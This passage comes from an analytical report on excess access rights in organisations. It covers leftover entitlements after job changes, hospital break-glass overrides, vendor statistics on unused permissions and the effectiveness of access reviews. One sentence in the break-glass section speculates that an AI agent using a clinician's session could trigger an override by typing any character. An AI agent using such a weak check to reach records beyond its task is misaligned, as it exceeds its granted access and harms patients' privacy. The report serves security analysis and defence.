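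Sinclair and colleagues heard of cases at the banks in which 50–90% of the people with access to a particular data store also had access they no longer needed from earlier work. That range is a share of people, not of entitlements. The cases also came from conversations, in which people tend to bring up the worst examples. IT staff at the banks joked that anyone could reconstruct an employee's career from the employee's entitlements. The next question is whether leftover access keeps growing with each move, as the joke suggests.

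### How leftovers add up over a career

Suppose each job brings 100 new entitlements, no two jobs share any, and a person who changes jobs keeps 20% of the old job's entitlements. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any of the studies. How many old entitlements Ruth has then depends on what happens to the ones she kept when she changes jobs again.

If nobody removes Ruth's leftover entitlements, each move adds another 20. She has 60 after three moves, and there is no limit to the total.

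If every move instead sets off a clean-out of all her old access, including the leftovers from still earlier jobs, the total settles down. At each move she has 100 entitlements from the job she is leaving plus her existing leftovers, L, and 20% of all of it survives:

new L = 0.2 × (100 + L)

This gives 20 after one move, 24 after two and 24.8 after three. The total levels off at 25, where each move adds as many leftovers as it removes. In general, if each job brings K entitlements and a share s survives a move, n moves leave n × s × K leftovers if none are removed later. If each move repeats the clean-out, the total is K × s × (1 − sⁿ) / (1 − s), which approaches K × s / (1 − s).

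The table adds a less thorough firm, where 80% of old access survives a move.

| Moves | 20% survive, no later removal | 20% survive, clean-out at every move | 80% survive, no later removal | 80% survive, clean-out at every move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 40 | 24 | 160 | 144 |
| 3 | 60 | 25 | 240 | 195 |
| 10 | 200 | 25 | 800 | 357 |
| Eventually | No limit | 25 | No limit | 400 |

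Levelling off keeps leftover access low only if the clean-outs are thorough. If 80% of leftover entitlements survive each clean-out, the ceiling is 400, four times as many as a single job comes with, and someone who has moved three times has less than half that number. Few people change jobs often enough within one firm to reach the ceiling, so over a normal career their leftovers would seem to keep growing.

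Repeating the clean-out at every move changes the age of the leftover entitlements more than their total. At 20% survival, someone who has moved three times would have fewer than one entitlement left from the first job, 4 from the second and 20 from the third. If each job's entitlements were cleaned out only once, when the person left that job, 20 would remain from each. The bankers' joke about reading a career from someone's entitlements would make sense only in a firm with poor clean-outs, because thorough, repeated ones would remove almost every trace of the early jobs. At 80% survival, about 51, 64 and 80 entitlements would remain from the three earlier jobs, enough to reconstruct a career.

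So the evidence doesn't show whether leftovers grow without limit or approach a high ceiling. It is evidence against their levelling off near 25, at least in the organisations the auditors examined. That would require a thorough clean-out at every move, but the Norwegian trusts had no routine for one and the American agencies didn't do it consistently. Some private companies may do better. The interviewee who described the transition period to Kern and colleagues said that the company removes outdated access afterwards, although nobody measured how much.

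None of these studies followed the same people through several moves. A firm with good transaction logs could do this by taking everyone who has moved at least three times and calculating, for each earlier job, the share of that job's unneeded entitlements that the person still has. If the shares are similar for old and recent jobs, later moves are removing nothing. If the share falls steadily the older the job is, old access is being removed, and the firm would need to check the removal dates to see whether they followed moves or periodic access reviews.

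The model doesn't account for the fact that jobs in the same firm usually share some entitlements, which would lower its totals. It also leaves out exceptions, which accumulate over time even for someone who never changes jobs. Suppose Ruth receives five exceptional entitlements a year and the firm's process for movers covers only roles. After eight years she has 40 entitlements from exceptions alone, more than a thorough clean-out would ever leave her from her old jobs.

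### Exceptions that outlive their reason

People ask for exceptions when they need them, just as they ask for access when they start a new job. But an exception is even less likely to be revoked, because the end of a project, unlike a job change, usually leaves no personnel record. Sinclair and colleagues describe a "natural trap" in which IT departments grant whatever people ask for when there is no suitable manager to approve it, and then can't track when the need has passed.

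Setting an end date when granting access helps only if the system enforces it. The University Hospital of North Norway told Riksrevisjonen that ordinary access to a patient's record closed 30 days after discharge or the last consultation. In the spring of 2014, the auditors found that a doctor in general medicine could still open a patient's psychiatric and addiction record, although the patient's last contact with the general side of the hospital had been in November 2013.

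Hospitals also rely on an emergency exception, often called "break-glass" access. A clinician who is denied access can override the denial by stating a reason, and the system records what happened. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, a 2009 thesis, explains that hospitals rely on this because care is unpredictable and hard to capture in strict rules, and because getting the information matters more than privacy in a crisis.

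Letting staff override access rules relies on these exceptions being rare enough for somebody to check. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) tested this using the access logs of a hospital whose record system made extensive use of exceptions. Staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was too large to audit for misuse, and many of the recorded reasons were standard phrases or otherwise uninformative. The informative reasons showed which regular needs the ordinary access rules had missed.

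Hospitals can use this to reduce overrides by granting ordinary access where overrides are common. Whether this also reduces excess access depends on how broadly they grant it. If nurses on one ward constantly override the rules to read another ward's referrals, the hospital could give them access to those referrals. Giving every nurse access to every referral would also stop the overrides, but it would leave much more excess access.

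Eight years later, the Norwegian auditors found similar problems with the reasons staff gave. Staff had to choose a reason from a predefined list that they said didn't fit their work, and in all four trusts they could get past the requirement by typing any word or character. Oslo University Hospital had more than 100 million record look-ups a year. At the University Hospital of North Norway, staff carried out 45 log checks in three years. All four trusts admitted that their methods weren't suited to detecting snooping by employees.

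Emergency access makes excess authority harder to measure. An override lasts from 1 hour in Oslo to 24 hours in North Norway, so it may leave no entitlement behind. But the right to override is permanent, and the person can use it whenever they like. An auditor who counts only ordinary grants would miss all the access it provides. Some staff don't know they have this right. In one Oslo department, neither a nurse nor the nurse's two levels of management knew that the nurse could open records this way. If the system accepts any character as a reason for an override, an AI agent working through a clinician's session could presumably enter one too, though none of these studies tested that.

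Other exceptions begin with an "access denied" error. Someone can't open a file they need, and an administrator changes settings until they can. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) examined how such repairs go wrong. Many of the resulting security mistakes came from trial and error, which the study attributes largely to software that doesn't show why it refused the request. According to Shen, Shan and Zhou's *Multiview* (2023), 38.1% of the cases in the study introduced a security misconfiguration.

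One of their examples shows how this happens. Alice, a graduate student volunteer, needs to read the folder of 2021 applications. The web server blocks her because only staff may open it. The careful fix is to write a rule for that folder alone. It is easier to let Alice read the applications for every year, and easier still to add her to the staff group, which also gives her all the other access that staff have. All three fixes remove the error, so neither Alice nor the administrator has any reason to notice the excess access.

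Alice is also likely to remain in the staff group after she stops volunteering, because the group's member list will show her name but not that she was added to give her access to the folder.

Shen and colleagues built a tool that works out several possible fixes, keeps each as narrow as it can and shows what else each one would allow. They tested it on 11 professionals and 9 graduate students, who worked through five real problems. The share of insecure fixes fell from 44% without the tool to 2% with it, and diagnosis took 62% less time on average. These were experimental tasks and the researchers were testing their own invention, so the effect in daily work may be smaller. Still, the result suggests that administrators grant much of the excess access because they can't see the narrower option, and that choosing a narrower fix need not take longer.

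### The case for generous exceptions

The best argument against making exceptions difficult to obtain is that people who can't get access often find another way to it. Bartsch (2012), in *Broadening the Scope of Security Usability from the Individual to the Organizational*, argues that access control stops protecting anything both when permissions stay assigned after the need has ended and when restrictions are so tight that staff share passwords to finish their work.

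For *How Users Bypass Access Control*, Bartsch and Sasse (2012) asked 118 people at a multinational company how they had experienced and responded to access restrictions. Most of the problems came from the procedure for changing access, which could involve long waits, and from the decisions, which people with little experience sometimes made. Staff got around the restrictions by, for example, sharing passwords. The study relies on self-reports, so it probably misses some rule-breaking.

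In the Norwegian audit, staff in three of the four Oslo hospital departments said that employees had borrowed each other's user names and passwords. *Workarounds to Computer Access*, a paper on healthcare, argues that getting around the rules is often the only way to complete essential tasks.

Sinclair and Smith (2008), in *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control*, collected stories from several industries. At one oil refinery, a password protected the control room, but someone had written it on the door because anybody might need to go in and turn things off during a fire. The information security chief at a large American company spent the first part of each day getting around policies their own group had introduced. Some organisations had given up on restricting access in advance. Several medical institutions let every clinician see every patient's data,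 since wrongly refusing access could lead to a patient's death, and in a power company's control room anyone could do anything. These are anecdotes. Sinclair and Smith explain that better data are scarce because people who admit to breaking the rules can get into trouble.

Sharing a password usually gives away much more access than the exception it replaces. Suppose a colleague of Ruth's needs one entitlement for one day. If the firm refuses and the colleague borrows Ruth's account, the colleague gets all 200 of her entitlements, 199 of them unnecessary for the task, and the logs will show Ruth's name. The unnecessary ones include those left over from her time in purchasing and accounts, which an AI agent with full use of her account would also get. Even a sloppy exception of 10 entitlements would include only 9 unnecessary ones.

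Which option creates more excess access depends on how long each lasts. Borrowing the account for a day creates 199 entitlement-days of excess. The exception creates 9 on the first day and 10 on each later day, when the colleague no longer needs any of it. If nobody ends the exception, its total excess passes that of the borrowed account on the 21st day. But as long as Ruth doesn't change her password, the colleague can use her account again at any time, and refusing the exception is the worse choice.

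The argument for generosity therefore supports granting access quickly much more than it supports leaving it in place. An exception granted within minutes would remove most of the reason to borrow a password, even if the exception expired automatically at the end of the week. Bartsch and Sasse recommend simpler procedures for changing access and better support for the people who decide on it. They also suggest treating password sharing as a sign that the access rules are failing somewhere. Their interviews show why people share passwords, but not how much less they would do so if exceptions were faster.

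People who decide on access requests need support because each of them sees only some of the consequences. In a second paper, *Guiding Decisions on Authorization Policies*, Bartsch and Sasse (2012) point out that these people often have to answer on the spot and lean towards business or security depending on their role. A line manager loses a day's work when a request fails and may never hear about the consequences of granting too much. A security officer is in roughly the opposite position.

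Ordinary access can also become broader when staff can't get exceptions. In one of the Oslo departments for psychiatry and addiction, Riksrevisjonen found that patients' records stayed open to staff indefinitely after treatment had ended. Staff said this was because the employee concerned had no right to reopen a closed record by stating a reason.

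## How much unneeded access do people hold?

Published estimates of unneeded access run from about a fifth of what people hold to nearly all of it. The lowest comes from Baumer and colleagues, whose ten experts put the excessive share at 22.8% on average. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* found that workers left 96% of their permissions unused. Oso sells access-control software and did the research with Cyera, a data-security company. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that accounts on the three main cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions, and its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* put the share used at 2%. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) classed 99.8% of automated workflows on GitHub as over-privileged.

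| Source | Sample | Share of what? | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumer and colleagues | 10 experts in Germany | Entitlements in medium and large organisations | Expert judgement | 22.8% excessive |
| Oso | 2.4 million workers | 3.6 billion application permissions | No use in 90 days | 96% unused |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Over 500 risk assessments | Cloud permissions of people and software | No recorded use | 99% unused |
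| Microsoft, 2024 | 209 million accounts | Cloud permissions of people and software | No recorded use | 98% unused |
| Koishybayev and colleagues | 213,854 repositories | 447,238 workflows | Default write access left in place | 99.8% over-privileged |

Only the experts estimated excess authority directly, drawing on their experience. Six were consultants, most of whom had worked for at least 15 clients. Three others ran access systems inside a company, and one built the software. The researchers asked for the estimate during interviews about improving access reviews, and nobody checked it against records. The answers had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 27% for the average. That interval is for the average belief among experts of this kind, who could all be wrong in the same direction, particularly as the researchers recruited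 them through personal and professional contacts.

### Unused and unneeded permissions

Oso's 96% figure is based on records of what people did over 90 days, so it counts access for rare duties as unused. Much of the unused access also seems to belong to people who never opened the application. In most applications, only 4 in 100 workers did anything during that period, and those workers used 17% of their permissions.

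If 4% of workers were active in every application and everyone held the same number of permissions, the share of permissions used would be 17% of 4%, or 0.7%, rather than 4%. For the share to reach 4%, active workers would have to hold about 24% of all permissions, which is possible if a few busy applications account for many of them. In that case, about 76 of every 96 unused permissions would belong to people who never opened the application and about 20 to people who did. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) supports its title with a different figure, the share of workers who never open an application, which is also 96%.

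If someone doesn't open an application during 90 days of observation, their whole account may be unnecessary, or the application may be an expenses system that they use every December. Some people would therefore notice if a company revoked unused access after only 90 days of observation, although Cyera argues that companies can revoke such access without anyone noticing.

In another respect, the 96% figure understates unused access. Oso counts a permission as fully used if the person exercises it once, even if they can read 1,000 documents and open only one. Workers touched 9% of the sensitive records they could reach.

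Rarely used but necessary permissions can't easily explain the gap between Oso's figure and the experts'. If both figures were true of the same company, people there would need 77.2% of their permissions but use no more than 4% in a quarter, leaving about 95% of the permissions they need unused in that time. More likely, the two figures cover different systems, or the experts had a looser standard of need in mind. Baumer and colleagues describe excess both as access without an actual need and as access that the security policy doesn't provide for. Overly broad roles that the policy endorses count as excess only under the first description.

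### Counting every operation in the cloud

Microsoft's figures are even higher, partly because cloud platforms divide access into so many separate permissions. The 2024 report counts 51,000, up from 40,000 a year earlier. More than half of all accounts were what Microsoft calls super identities, with access to all permissions and resources.

Nobody could use most of 51,000 permissions. The cloud users Sanders and Yue studied averaged 168 different actions over 16 months, which would be 0.3% of that total. The comparison is rough because the users' company used only one of the three platforms, but it suggests that a figure of 1% or 2% mostly reflects how many accounts have unlimited access.

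The method of averaging matters too. Suppose an administrator holds all 51,000 permissions and uses 510, while a clerk holds 100 and uses 60. Together they use 1.1% of what they hold, but the average of their individual shares, 1% and 60%, is 30.5%. Microsoft's wording fits either method.

Most of these accounts don't belong to people, either. Of the 209 million that Microsoft counted, 34.5 million were human and 174.3 million belonged to software such as apps and containers. That is about five to one, although Microsoft gives the ratio as ten to one in the same report. Software accounts used 3% of their permissions. They may be a useful comparison for an agent with its own identity, but they have no access left over from earlier jobs.

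### When one surplus permission is enough

A GitHub workflow is a script that automatically tests, builds or publishes software. GitHub gives each workflow a temporary token for the repository. At the time of the study, that token could read and write by default. Of the 447,238 workflows studied, about 900 (0.2%) set their own permissions, and the 99.8% figure counts all those that didn't.

Koishybayev and colleagues argued that most such automation doesn't need to change code, but they didn't test what each workflow needed. Some probably did need write access, because the researchers found the repositories by searching for events, such as code changes, that GitHub's automation account had created. The setting was also new, as GitHub (2021) announced it in April 2021, about three months before the sample ended. GitHub (2023) later made read-only access the default for new organisations but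 left existing ones unchanged. So the 99.8% reflects how rarely developers changed a default in 2021, and a new workflow today may well start with less access.

*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) compared the permissions granted in GitHub workflows with the permissions needed, using workflows collected in October 2026 for a revised version of the paper. A workflow consists of jobs, and each job runs a series of steps. GitHub sets permissions for the whole job, so every step receives all of them. The paper counted a job as over-privileged if any step had a permission that only another step needed. This resembles the job-to-task gap, since a job can have exactly the permissions its steps need between them and still be over-privileged.

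By this definition, 5,986 of 12,915 jobs (46.3%) were over-privileged. But the 12,915 include about 2,900 jobs that the researchers couldn't assess and 3,816 that they treated as having a single step. Single-step jobs can't be over-privileged under this definition. Among the 6,175 multi-step jobs whose needs were known, 97% were over-privileged.

The researchers then ran 39 of the jobs that had failed and recorded what each step used. Of these, 38 (97%) were again over-privileged. The number fell to 14 (36%) when the researchers left out three read permissions that cover public information.

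A yes-or-no test also doesn't measure how much surplus access there is. In another group of 42 over-privileged jobs, Moazen and colleagues found about two surplus permissions per job, and rated 59% of those permissions high or critical in severity. Surveys that count people have the same limitation, because someone with one surplus entitlement counts as much as someone with hundreds. For example, TechRadar reports that a survey of 1,000 technology and security chiefs by the vendor CloudEagle found excessive privileges among half of employees.

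### One account under three definitions

Ruth holds 200 entitlements, and her planning job needs 154 of them. Suppose she uses 50 in a 90-day period. Her job needs 45 of those, and she uses the other 5 out of habit. The table shows how her account scores under three definitions, before and after her firm removes access.

| | Held | Not needed for her job | Not used in 90 days | Over-privileged if anything is surplus |
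|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 200 | 46 (23%) | 150 (75%) | Yes |
| The firm removes all but one unused surplus entitlement | 155 | 1 (0.6%) | 110 (71%) | Yes |
| The firm removes all 46 | 154 | 0 (0%) | 109 (71%) | No |

If every employee had an account like Ruth's, a survey could truthfully report 23%, 75% or 100%, depending on the definition. Under the second and third definitions, removing 45 of her 46 surplus entitlements would appear to make little or no difference. The unused share would fall by only four points, because her job needs 109 of the 150 unused entitlements at other times of the year. If the firm removed everything she hadn't used, she would lose those 109 and keep the 5 surplus entitlements she uses out of habit.

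The unused share would be even higher if we counted individual operations instead of entitlements. If Ruth's 200 entitlements cover 5,000 operations and she performed 100 of them, she left 98% of her access unused.

Parkinson and colleagues cite the 1% and 99.8% figures as evidence that organisations rarely achieve least privilege. The figures support that general point, but they can't be used to estimate how much of an employee's access is unnecessary, because one mostly describes software accounts and the other describes a default setting.

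### Who benefits from a high figure?

Oso and Microsoft both published their figures alongside a product for reducing unused access. In Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are*, chief executive Graham Neray describes wanting this number for years to show customers how much access they could remove. Neray had promised to shave their head if they were wrong that business software gives people far too much access. Microsoft's 2023 report ends by inviting readers to try its Permissions Management tool, which the company retired in November 2025 (Dadzie, 2025, *Important change announcement*).

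A company's commercial interest can influence which measurement it puts in the headline, even if the measurement is accurate. Oso could have led with the 83% that active workers left unused. Companies would have learned more from that figure about the people who actually use their applications, but it is less striking.

Vendors also choose whom they study. Oso's data came from companies that already pay for tools to manage access or protect data, and Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026) quotes Neray as saying the average company is almost certainly worse. That may be right if these companies take more care than others. But some may have bought the tools because they had an unusually bad problem, so the data could either understate or overstate unneeded access at the average company.

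The lowest estimate has commercial ties too. Two of the four researchers behind it worked for Nexis, which sells the access-review software used in their experiment. A vendor may also want to show that its product works. Microsoft, for example, credits Permissions Management with helping to cut the share of inactive software accounts from 80% to 40% in a year, while the unused share of all permissions fell only from 99% to 98%.

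### How much comes from job history?

None of these datasets distinguishes between access left over from earlier jobs and access from roles that were too broad from the start, so the share of people's excess authority that comes from their job history is unknown. The experts gave a single percentage for all excessive access. Microsoft recommends adjusting permissions when employees change roles but doesn't report how much unused access those changes leave behind.

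Oso attributes unneeded access to both leftover permissions and over-broad roles. It describes permissions that companies grant to unblock a project and never revoke, but it also reports that more than 80% of access comes through static profiles, which are bundles of permissions much like roles. A quarter of users get all their access this way. These figures suggest that over-broad roles matter a great deal, but they don't measure how much unneeded access those roles cause, because someone can keep an old profile after changing jobs. Profiles also grow as companies add permissions for new work, which makes roles broader but doesn't add to leftover access.

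The source of the excess access is clear only in the GitHub study, where it was a default setting unrelated to anyone's job history.

The experts' estimate doesn't separate leftover access from access granted by over-broad roles, which makes it hard to predict how much excess a clean-up after job changes would remove. In the original example, removing Ruth's leftover access reduces the excess of an agent with all her access from 194 entitlements to 157. If only 5 of her 46 surplus entitlements were left over and the other 41 came from over-broad roles, the same clean-up would reduce it only to 189. Ruth's own excess is 23% in both cases, so the estimate can't distinguish them.

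A company could get a first estimate by comparing people who do the same job but arrived by different routes. Suppose planners hired from outside average 9 surplus entitlements, while those who transferred from other departments average 46. Over-broad roles would affect both groups, so most of the difference of 37 would probably be leftover access. The two groups should have spent similar time in the job, because exceptions also build up during that time. The comparison would underestimate the effect of job history if the company sets up new employees by copying a colleague's account.

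## How much excess do access reviews remove?

Organisations rely on access reviews to remove excess authority. In one large campaign, reviewers revoked only 1.2% of the access on their lists. If about a fifth of that access was excessive, as experts expect, nearly all of the excess remained.

### How a campaign runs

An organisation starts an access review campaign by listing who holds which access and dividing the list among managers and application administrators. *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management* (Groll, 2025) explains that these reviewers have to check every item by hand. The organisation documents the results for its auditors.

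A review can cover individual permissions or whole roles. If Ruth's manager reviews roles, the list might show that she holds the purchasing, accounts and planning roles, and the manager could remove the first two with two clicks. But the list wouldn't show the nine permissions in the planning role that planners don't need. A review of individual permissions would show those nine among 191 others.

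Baumer and colleagues name four sets of rules that require periodic reviews: the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on company accounts), the Basel III banking standards, the German financial regulator's MaRisk rules on risk management, and HIPAA (a US law that covers health data). Groll, however, says that Sarbanes-Oxley, the Basel rules and the German government's IT security guidelines explicitly require least privilege, and that auditors often require reviews to enforce it.

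A company can therefore hold a review that satisfies its auditors but removes little access. Kern (2026) writes in *Data Quality in Identity and Access Management* that this often happens. Several of the people Kern and colleagues interviewed said that reviewers see the work as a punishment, and that companies couldn't make them do it without outside pressure.

According to Baumer and colleagues, the rules usually require only a yearly review. Some organisations hold one every quarter in case too few reviewers take part in any one review. A large organisation may not finish one review before the next begins.

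### One campaign, 71,464 decisions

*Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021) analysed a quarterly access review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees, which Kern describes as a large telecommunications provider. The company asked 855 reviewers to check the access of 10,891 employees to 13 applications.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
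| Keep the access | 67,116 | 93.9% |
| Remove the access | 887 | 1.2% |
| No decision | 3,461 | 4.8% |

On average, each reviewer had 84 decisions to make and revoked about one permission.

Groll and colleagues attribute the missing decisions to causes such as illness and technical problems. Missing decisions outnumbered revocations almost four to one, so it matters what a company does when nobody answers. If it leaves the access in place, ignoring the campaign has the same effect as approving everything. If it removes the access, people will lose a lot of permissions they need. Suppose 22.8% of the 3,461 undecided items were excessive, in line with the average estimate of Baumer and colleagues' ten experts. Removing all 3,461 would eliminate 789 excess permissions, almost as many as the reviewers revoked, but also 2,672 needed ones.

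The campaign probably covered only part of employees' access. The lists contained fewer than 7 permissions per employee, while the financial company that Kern and colleagues studied had about 500 grants per user across 662 applications. The two companies may count access differently, but a company this size probably has more than 13 applications. The campaign couldn't remove excess access to any application it left out.

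### Finding wrong approvals

Groll and colleagues wanted to identify bad review decisions without a list of correct ones. They adapted a method from crowd labelling, in which large numbers of people sort data into categories, such as pictures of galaxies by shape. Several people usually label the same picture, so a majority vote can expose mistakes. But in an access review, usually only one person decides on each item.

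The method simulates the missing votes. It trains a separate model on each reviewer's past decisions, using attributes of the employee and the permission, such as the employee's job. Each model then predicts what its reviewer would have decided about an item on someone else's list. To check one reviewer's approval, the method counts the votes of all the other reviewers' models.

In the first trial, the models voted to keep almost everything. They had learned mostly from approvals, and many had to vote on departments or applications that their reviewers had never dealt with. Some had learned from a single decision. Groll and colleagues therefore gave each model an experience score, which is higher if its reviewer has decided many similar cases. The quality of an approval is then:

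q = total experience of the models that vote to keep / total experience of all the models

The method flags an approval if q is below a threshold that the researchers choose, which was 0.6 in the final test.

For example, suppose Ruth's manager lets her keep the right to create suppliers, and ten other models vote on it. Two models, based on reviewers who often deal with purchasing, have experience scores of 0.9 each and vote to remove the right. The other eight have scores of 0.1 each and vote to keep it. In a simple count, 80% of the votes match the manager's decision. Weighted by experience, that share, q, is 0.8 / 2.6, or 0.31, so the method flags the approval.

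The researchers tested this on one large application where reviewers had approved 34,744 permissions and revoked 383. The method flagged 33 of the approvals, and experts from the project's two companies helped confirm that 30 were wrong. In one case, two employees had left the company during the previous month. Their manager knew and marked their access for removal, but a system administrator who hadn't heard approved four of their other permissions. Other reviewers had apparently clicked the wrong button or decided too quickly.

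The 30 errors don't show how many approvals were wrong, because Groll and colleagues set a strict threshold to give the experts a short list to check. If 22.8% of the access to this application was excessive, there were about 8,250 excess permissions, and the revocations and confirmed errors together account for 5% of them. Like rules learned from past job changes, the method can't find mistakes that most people make.

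Even so, the method could make a second check much more productive. Reviewers in the full campaign revoked one permission for every 77 decisions, while the experts found 30 errors in 33 approvals. Each expert check took more work because the experts discussed the cases in workshops. A company could use the method after every campaign and send the flagged approvals to a different reviewer.

### What share of the excess goes?

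Nobody measured how much of the telecommunications company's access was excessive, so estimating what the campaign achieved requires a figure from elsewhere. Baumer and colleagues compare the 1.2% of permissions that reviewers revoked with their experts' estimate that 22.8% are excessive. If that estimate held for this company, 16,294 of the 71,464 permissions were excessive. Even if all 887 revocations were correct, the campaign would have removed only 5.4% of the excess, lowering the excessive share of people's access from 22.8% to 21.8%.

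If each later campaign also removed 5.4% of the remaining excess and nobody acquired any more, about 80% of the original excess would be left after four campaigns, or one year at this company. Halving it would take 12 or 13 campaigns, which is just over three years.

At this rate, a campaign would remove two or three of Ruth's 46 excess entitlements. An AI agent with all her access would still have 191 or 192 entitlements that it doesn't need for the monthly report, down from 194.

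People also acquire new excess. Suppose Ruth receives five exceptional entitlements a year and soon stops needing them. If each review campaign removes 5.4% of the unneeded entitlements, their number would eventually level off at about 22 with quarterly campaigns and about 87 with yearly ones. Reaching the yearly level would take several decades, so in practice the number would grow throughout her career.

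All these results depend on the 22.8%, which is an average of ten opinions about other organisations. The next table shows what the same 887 revocations would mean if the company had started with less excess. The last column assumes that each campaign removes the same share of the remaining excess.

| Excessive share before the campaign | Excess removed by one campaign | Excess left after four |
|---|---|---|
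| 22.8% | 5% | 80% |
| 10% | 12% | 59% |
| 5% | 25% | 32% |
| 2.5% | 50% | 6% |

The company held reviews every quarter, so it may well have had less excess than the experts' average. Earlier campaigns could have removed the obvious cases, and a low revocation rate would then partly reflect their success. However, the experts also work with organisations that hold reviews. Each expert had been involved in at least four reviews, and one had been involved in 120, so their estimate probably describes access that has already been through several campaigns. If the obvious cases had already gone, later campaigns would probably remove a smaller share than this one did, which would make the four-campaign calculation too optimistic.

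The calculation also assumes that every revocation was correct and took effect. Some reviewers probably revoked access that people needed. Others may have revoked one grant while the employee kept the same access through another.

The campaign could have removed half the excess only if just 2.5% of the reviewed access was excessive to begin with, about a ninth of the experts' estimate. That is possible for 13 closely managed applications, but it would make the company very unusual if the experts are even roughly right. It seems more likely that the campaign removed between a twentieth and a quarter of the excess.

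The campaign study and the experts' estimate both come from researchers with links to Nexis, which benefits from evidence that ordinary reviews work badly. This conflict of interest matters less for the campaign results because they are simple counts.

A company could measure, rather than estimate, how much excess access its reviewers catch by adding fictitious entries to the review lists, showing employees with access they clearly don't need. Crowd-labelling projects often check people's accuracy in a similar way, using test items with known answers. If reviewers rejected only 10 out of 100 fictitious entries, they would probably be missing most of the real excess too.

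### Students did much better

Baumer and colleagues ran an experiment in which they knew the correct decision for every entitlement. They recruited 102 participants at a German university, most of whom studied business informatics or IT security. Each played the manager of a fictional marketing department with graphic design, social media and events teams. A one-page document described each team's work and explained the harm that excessive or missing access could cause. The participants then reviewed 160 entitlements, half of which were excessive.

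On average, the students took 22 minutes and cut the share of entitlements that were excessive from 50% to 21.6%. Based on the reported averages, they removed about 61 of the 80 excess entitlements, or roughly three-quarters, and wrongly revoked about 9 of the 80 that people needed. All but three of the 102 students improved on the starting position by the researchers' test, which required reducing excess without losing balanced accuracy.

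The experiment also tested whether a preselected answer would change people's decisions. A third of the participants saw "accept" already selected for every entitlement, a third saw "reject", and a third had to choose for themselves. All of them could change any answer.

| Preselected answer | Average time | Entitlements revoked | Excessive share afterwards | Needed share of withheld access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
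| None | 26 minutes | 67.5 | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Accept | 19 minutes | 66.1 | 20.8% | 2.2% |
| Reject | 21 minutes | 77.2 | 22.9% | 3.9% |

Students revoked about ten more entitlements when "reject" was the default, but they weren't more accurate. The share of excessive access and the share of withheld access that people needed were both slightly higher than in the group without a default, although neither difference was statistically significant. Preselecting either answer saved time and made the task less frustrating.

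The experts had worried that reviewers would accept a preselected answer without thinking. Two participants seemed to do this. One who saw "accept" preselected accepted everything, and one who saw "reject" preselected rejected everything. But most participants didn't simply follow the default. Those who saw "accept" revoked almost as many entitlements as those who saw no default.

Taking longer didn't generally make people more accurate, but rushing seems to have made them worse. The six fastest participants took six minutes or less, and their balanced accuracy averaged 77.1%, lower than the 87.2% they would have scored by changing nothing. A company could watch for very fast reviews, although a quick reviewer may know the staff well. Baumer and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers how well they think they did, because the students' opinions of their performance matched their results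 fairly closely. Managers may be less candid if they think admitting to a poor review will lead to more work.

### Why did managers revoke so little?

The students removed about three-quarters of the excess, while the company's reviewers may have removed only a twentieth. The most obvious difference is that the students knew what each team's work required. The experimenters designed the case so that a careful reader could work out every answer from one page. Real reviewers may not know what a permission does or that an employee has changed jobs. The administrator who approved access for the two former employees didn't know they had left, although their manager did.

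The students also had much more excess to find. Half the entitlements they reviewed were excessive, so approving everything would have been right only half the time. If only 22.8% of access is excessive, approving everything is right 77.2% of the time, which makes it tempting for a manager who can't tell which access is needed.

Managers who review access also risk more blame for a wrong revocation than for a wrong approval. Wrong revocations come to light sooner, and Baumer and colleagues point out that they are clearly the reviewer's fault, whereas the reviewer shares the blame for a wrong approval with everyone who approved the same access before. People who approve an AI agent's permission requests may face a similar imbalance.

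For example, suppose a manager expects a wrong revocation to cause them nine times as much trouble as a wrong approval. To minimise trouble, they should revoke access only if the probability that it is excessive is above 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. If they start from the experts' average of 22.8%, they need evidence that is about 30 times as likely to appear when access is excessive as when it is needed. A student who cares equally about both mistakes, and starts from 50%, can revoke access on any evidence that makes it more likely to be excessive than needed. The manager could act on news that an employee has left, but not on a vague suspicion about an unfamiliar permission.

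The number of decisions is a less convincing explanation, at least for the average reviewer. The students spent about 8 seconds on each entitlement, and at that pace the company's average reviewer would finish their 84 decisions in less than 12 minutes. But the workload may have varied widely, and an administrator with thousands of items would need hours. Managers must also fit reviews around their main job and repeat them every few months, while the students did one review and had a chance of winning a €100 gift card.

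The preference for leaving things as they are probably explains some of the gap, but not most of it. Even without a preselected answer, students kept 57.8% of the entitlements when only 50% were needed, although revoking too many would have harmed nobody. Baumer and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to change existing access. They varied only the preselected answer, so their experiment can't separate the other explanations. A company could test whether information matters by giving half its managers a one-page description of what each job requires and comparing how many test entries the two groups reject.

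### Better screens and automated advice

Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, looked for ways to make access reviews easier. They interviewed security practitioners, who said the main difficulties were the scale and frequency of reviews, technical complexity, human error and exceptional cases. The researchers concluded that a reviewer needs to understand the employee, their job, their access rights and how the access policy has changed.

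They then designed a review screen called AuthzMap and compared it with two commercial systems in an experiment with 340 participants. (Jaferian's thesis from the same year, *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*, gives the figure as 430.) Like the preselected answers, AuthzMap mainly saved time. People worked more efficiently with it in five of the seven tasks, but they were more accurate in only one and less accurate in another.

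Baumer and colleagues' experts had other suggestions, such as grouping related decisions. If someone has left the company, a manager could revoke all their access at once instead of item by item. A company could also ask reviewers only about access that is new or has changed since the last campaign. This would shorten the lists, but it would leave old mistakes in place, because a purchasing right that Ruth's manager wrongly approved once might never be reviewed again. A job change would have to count as a change to all of a person's access.

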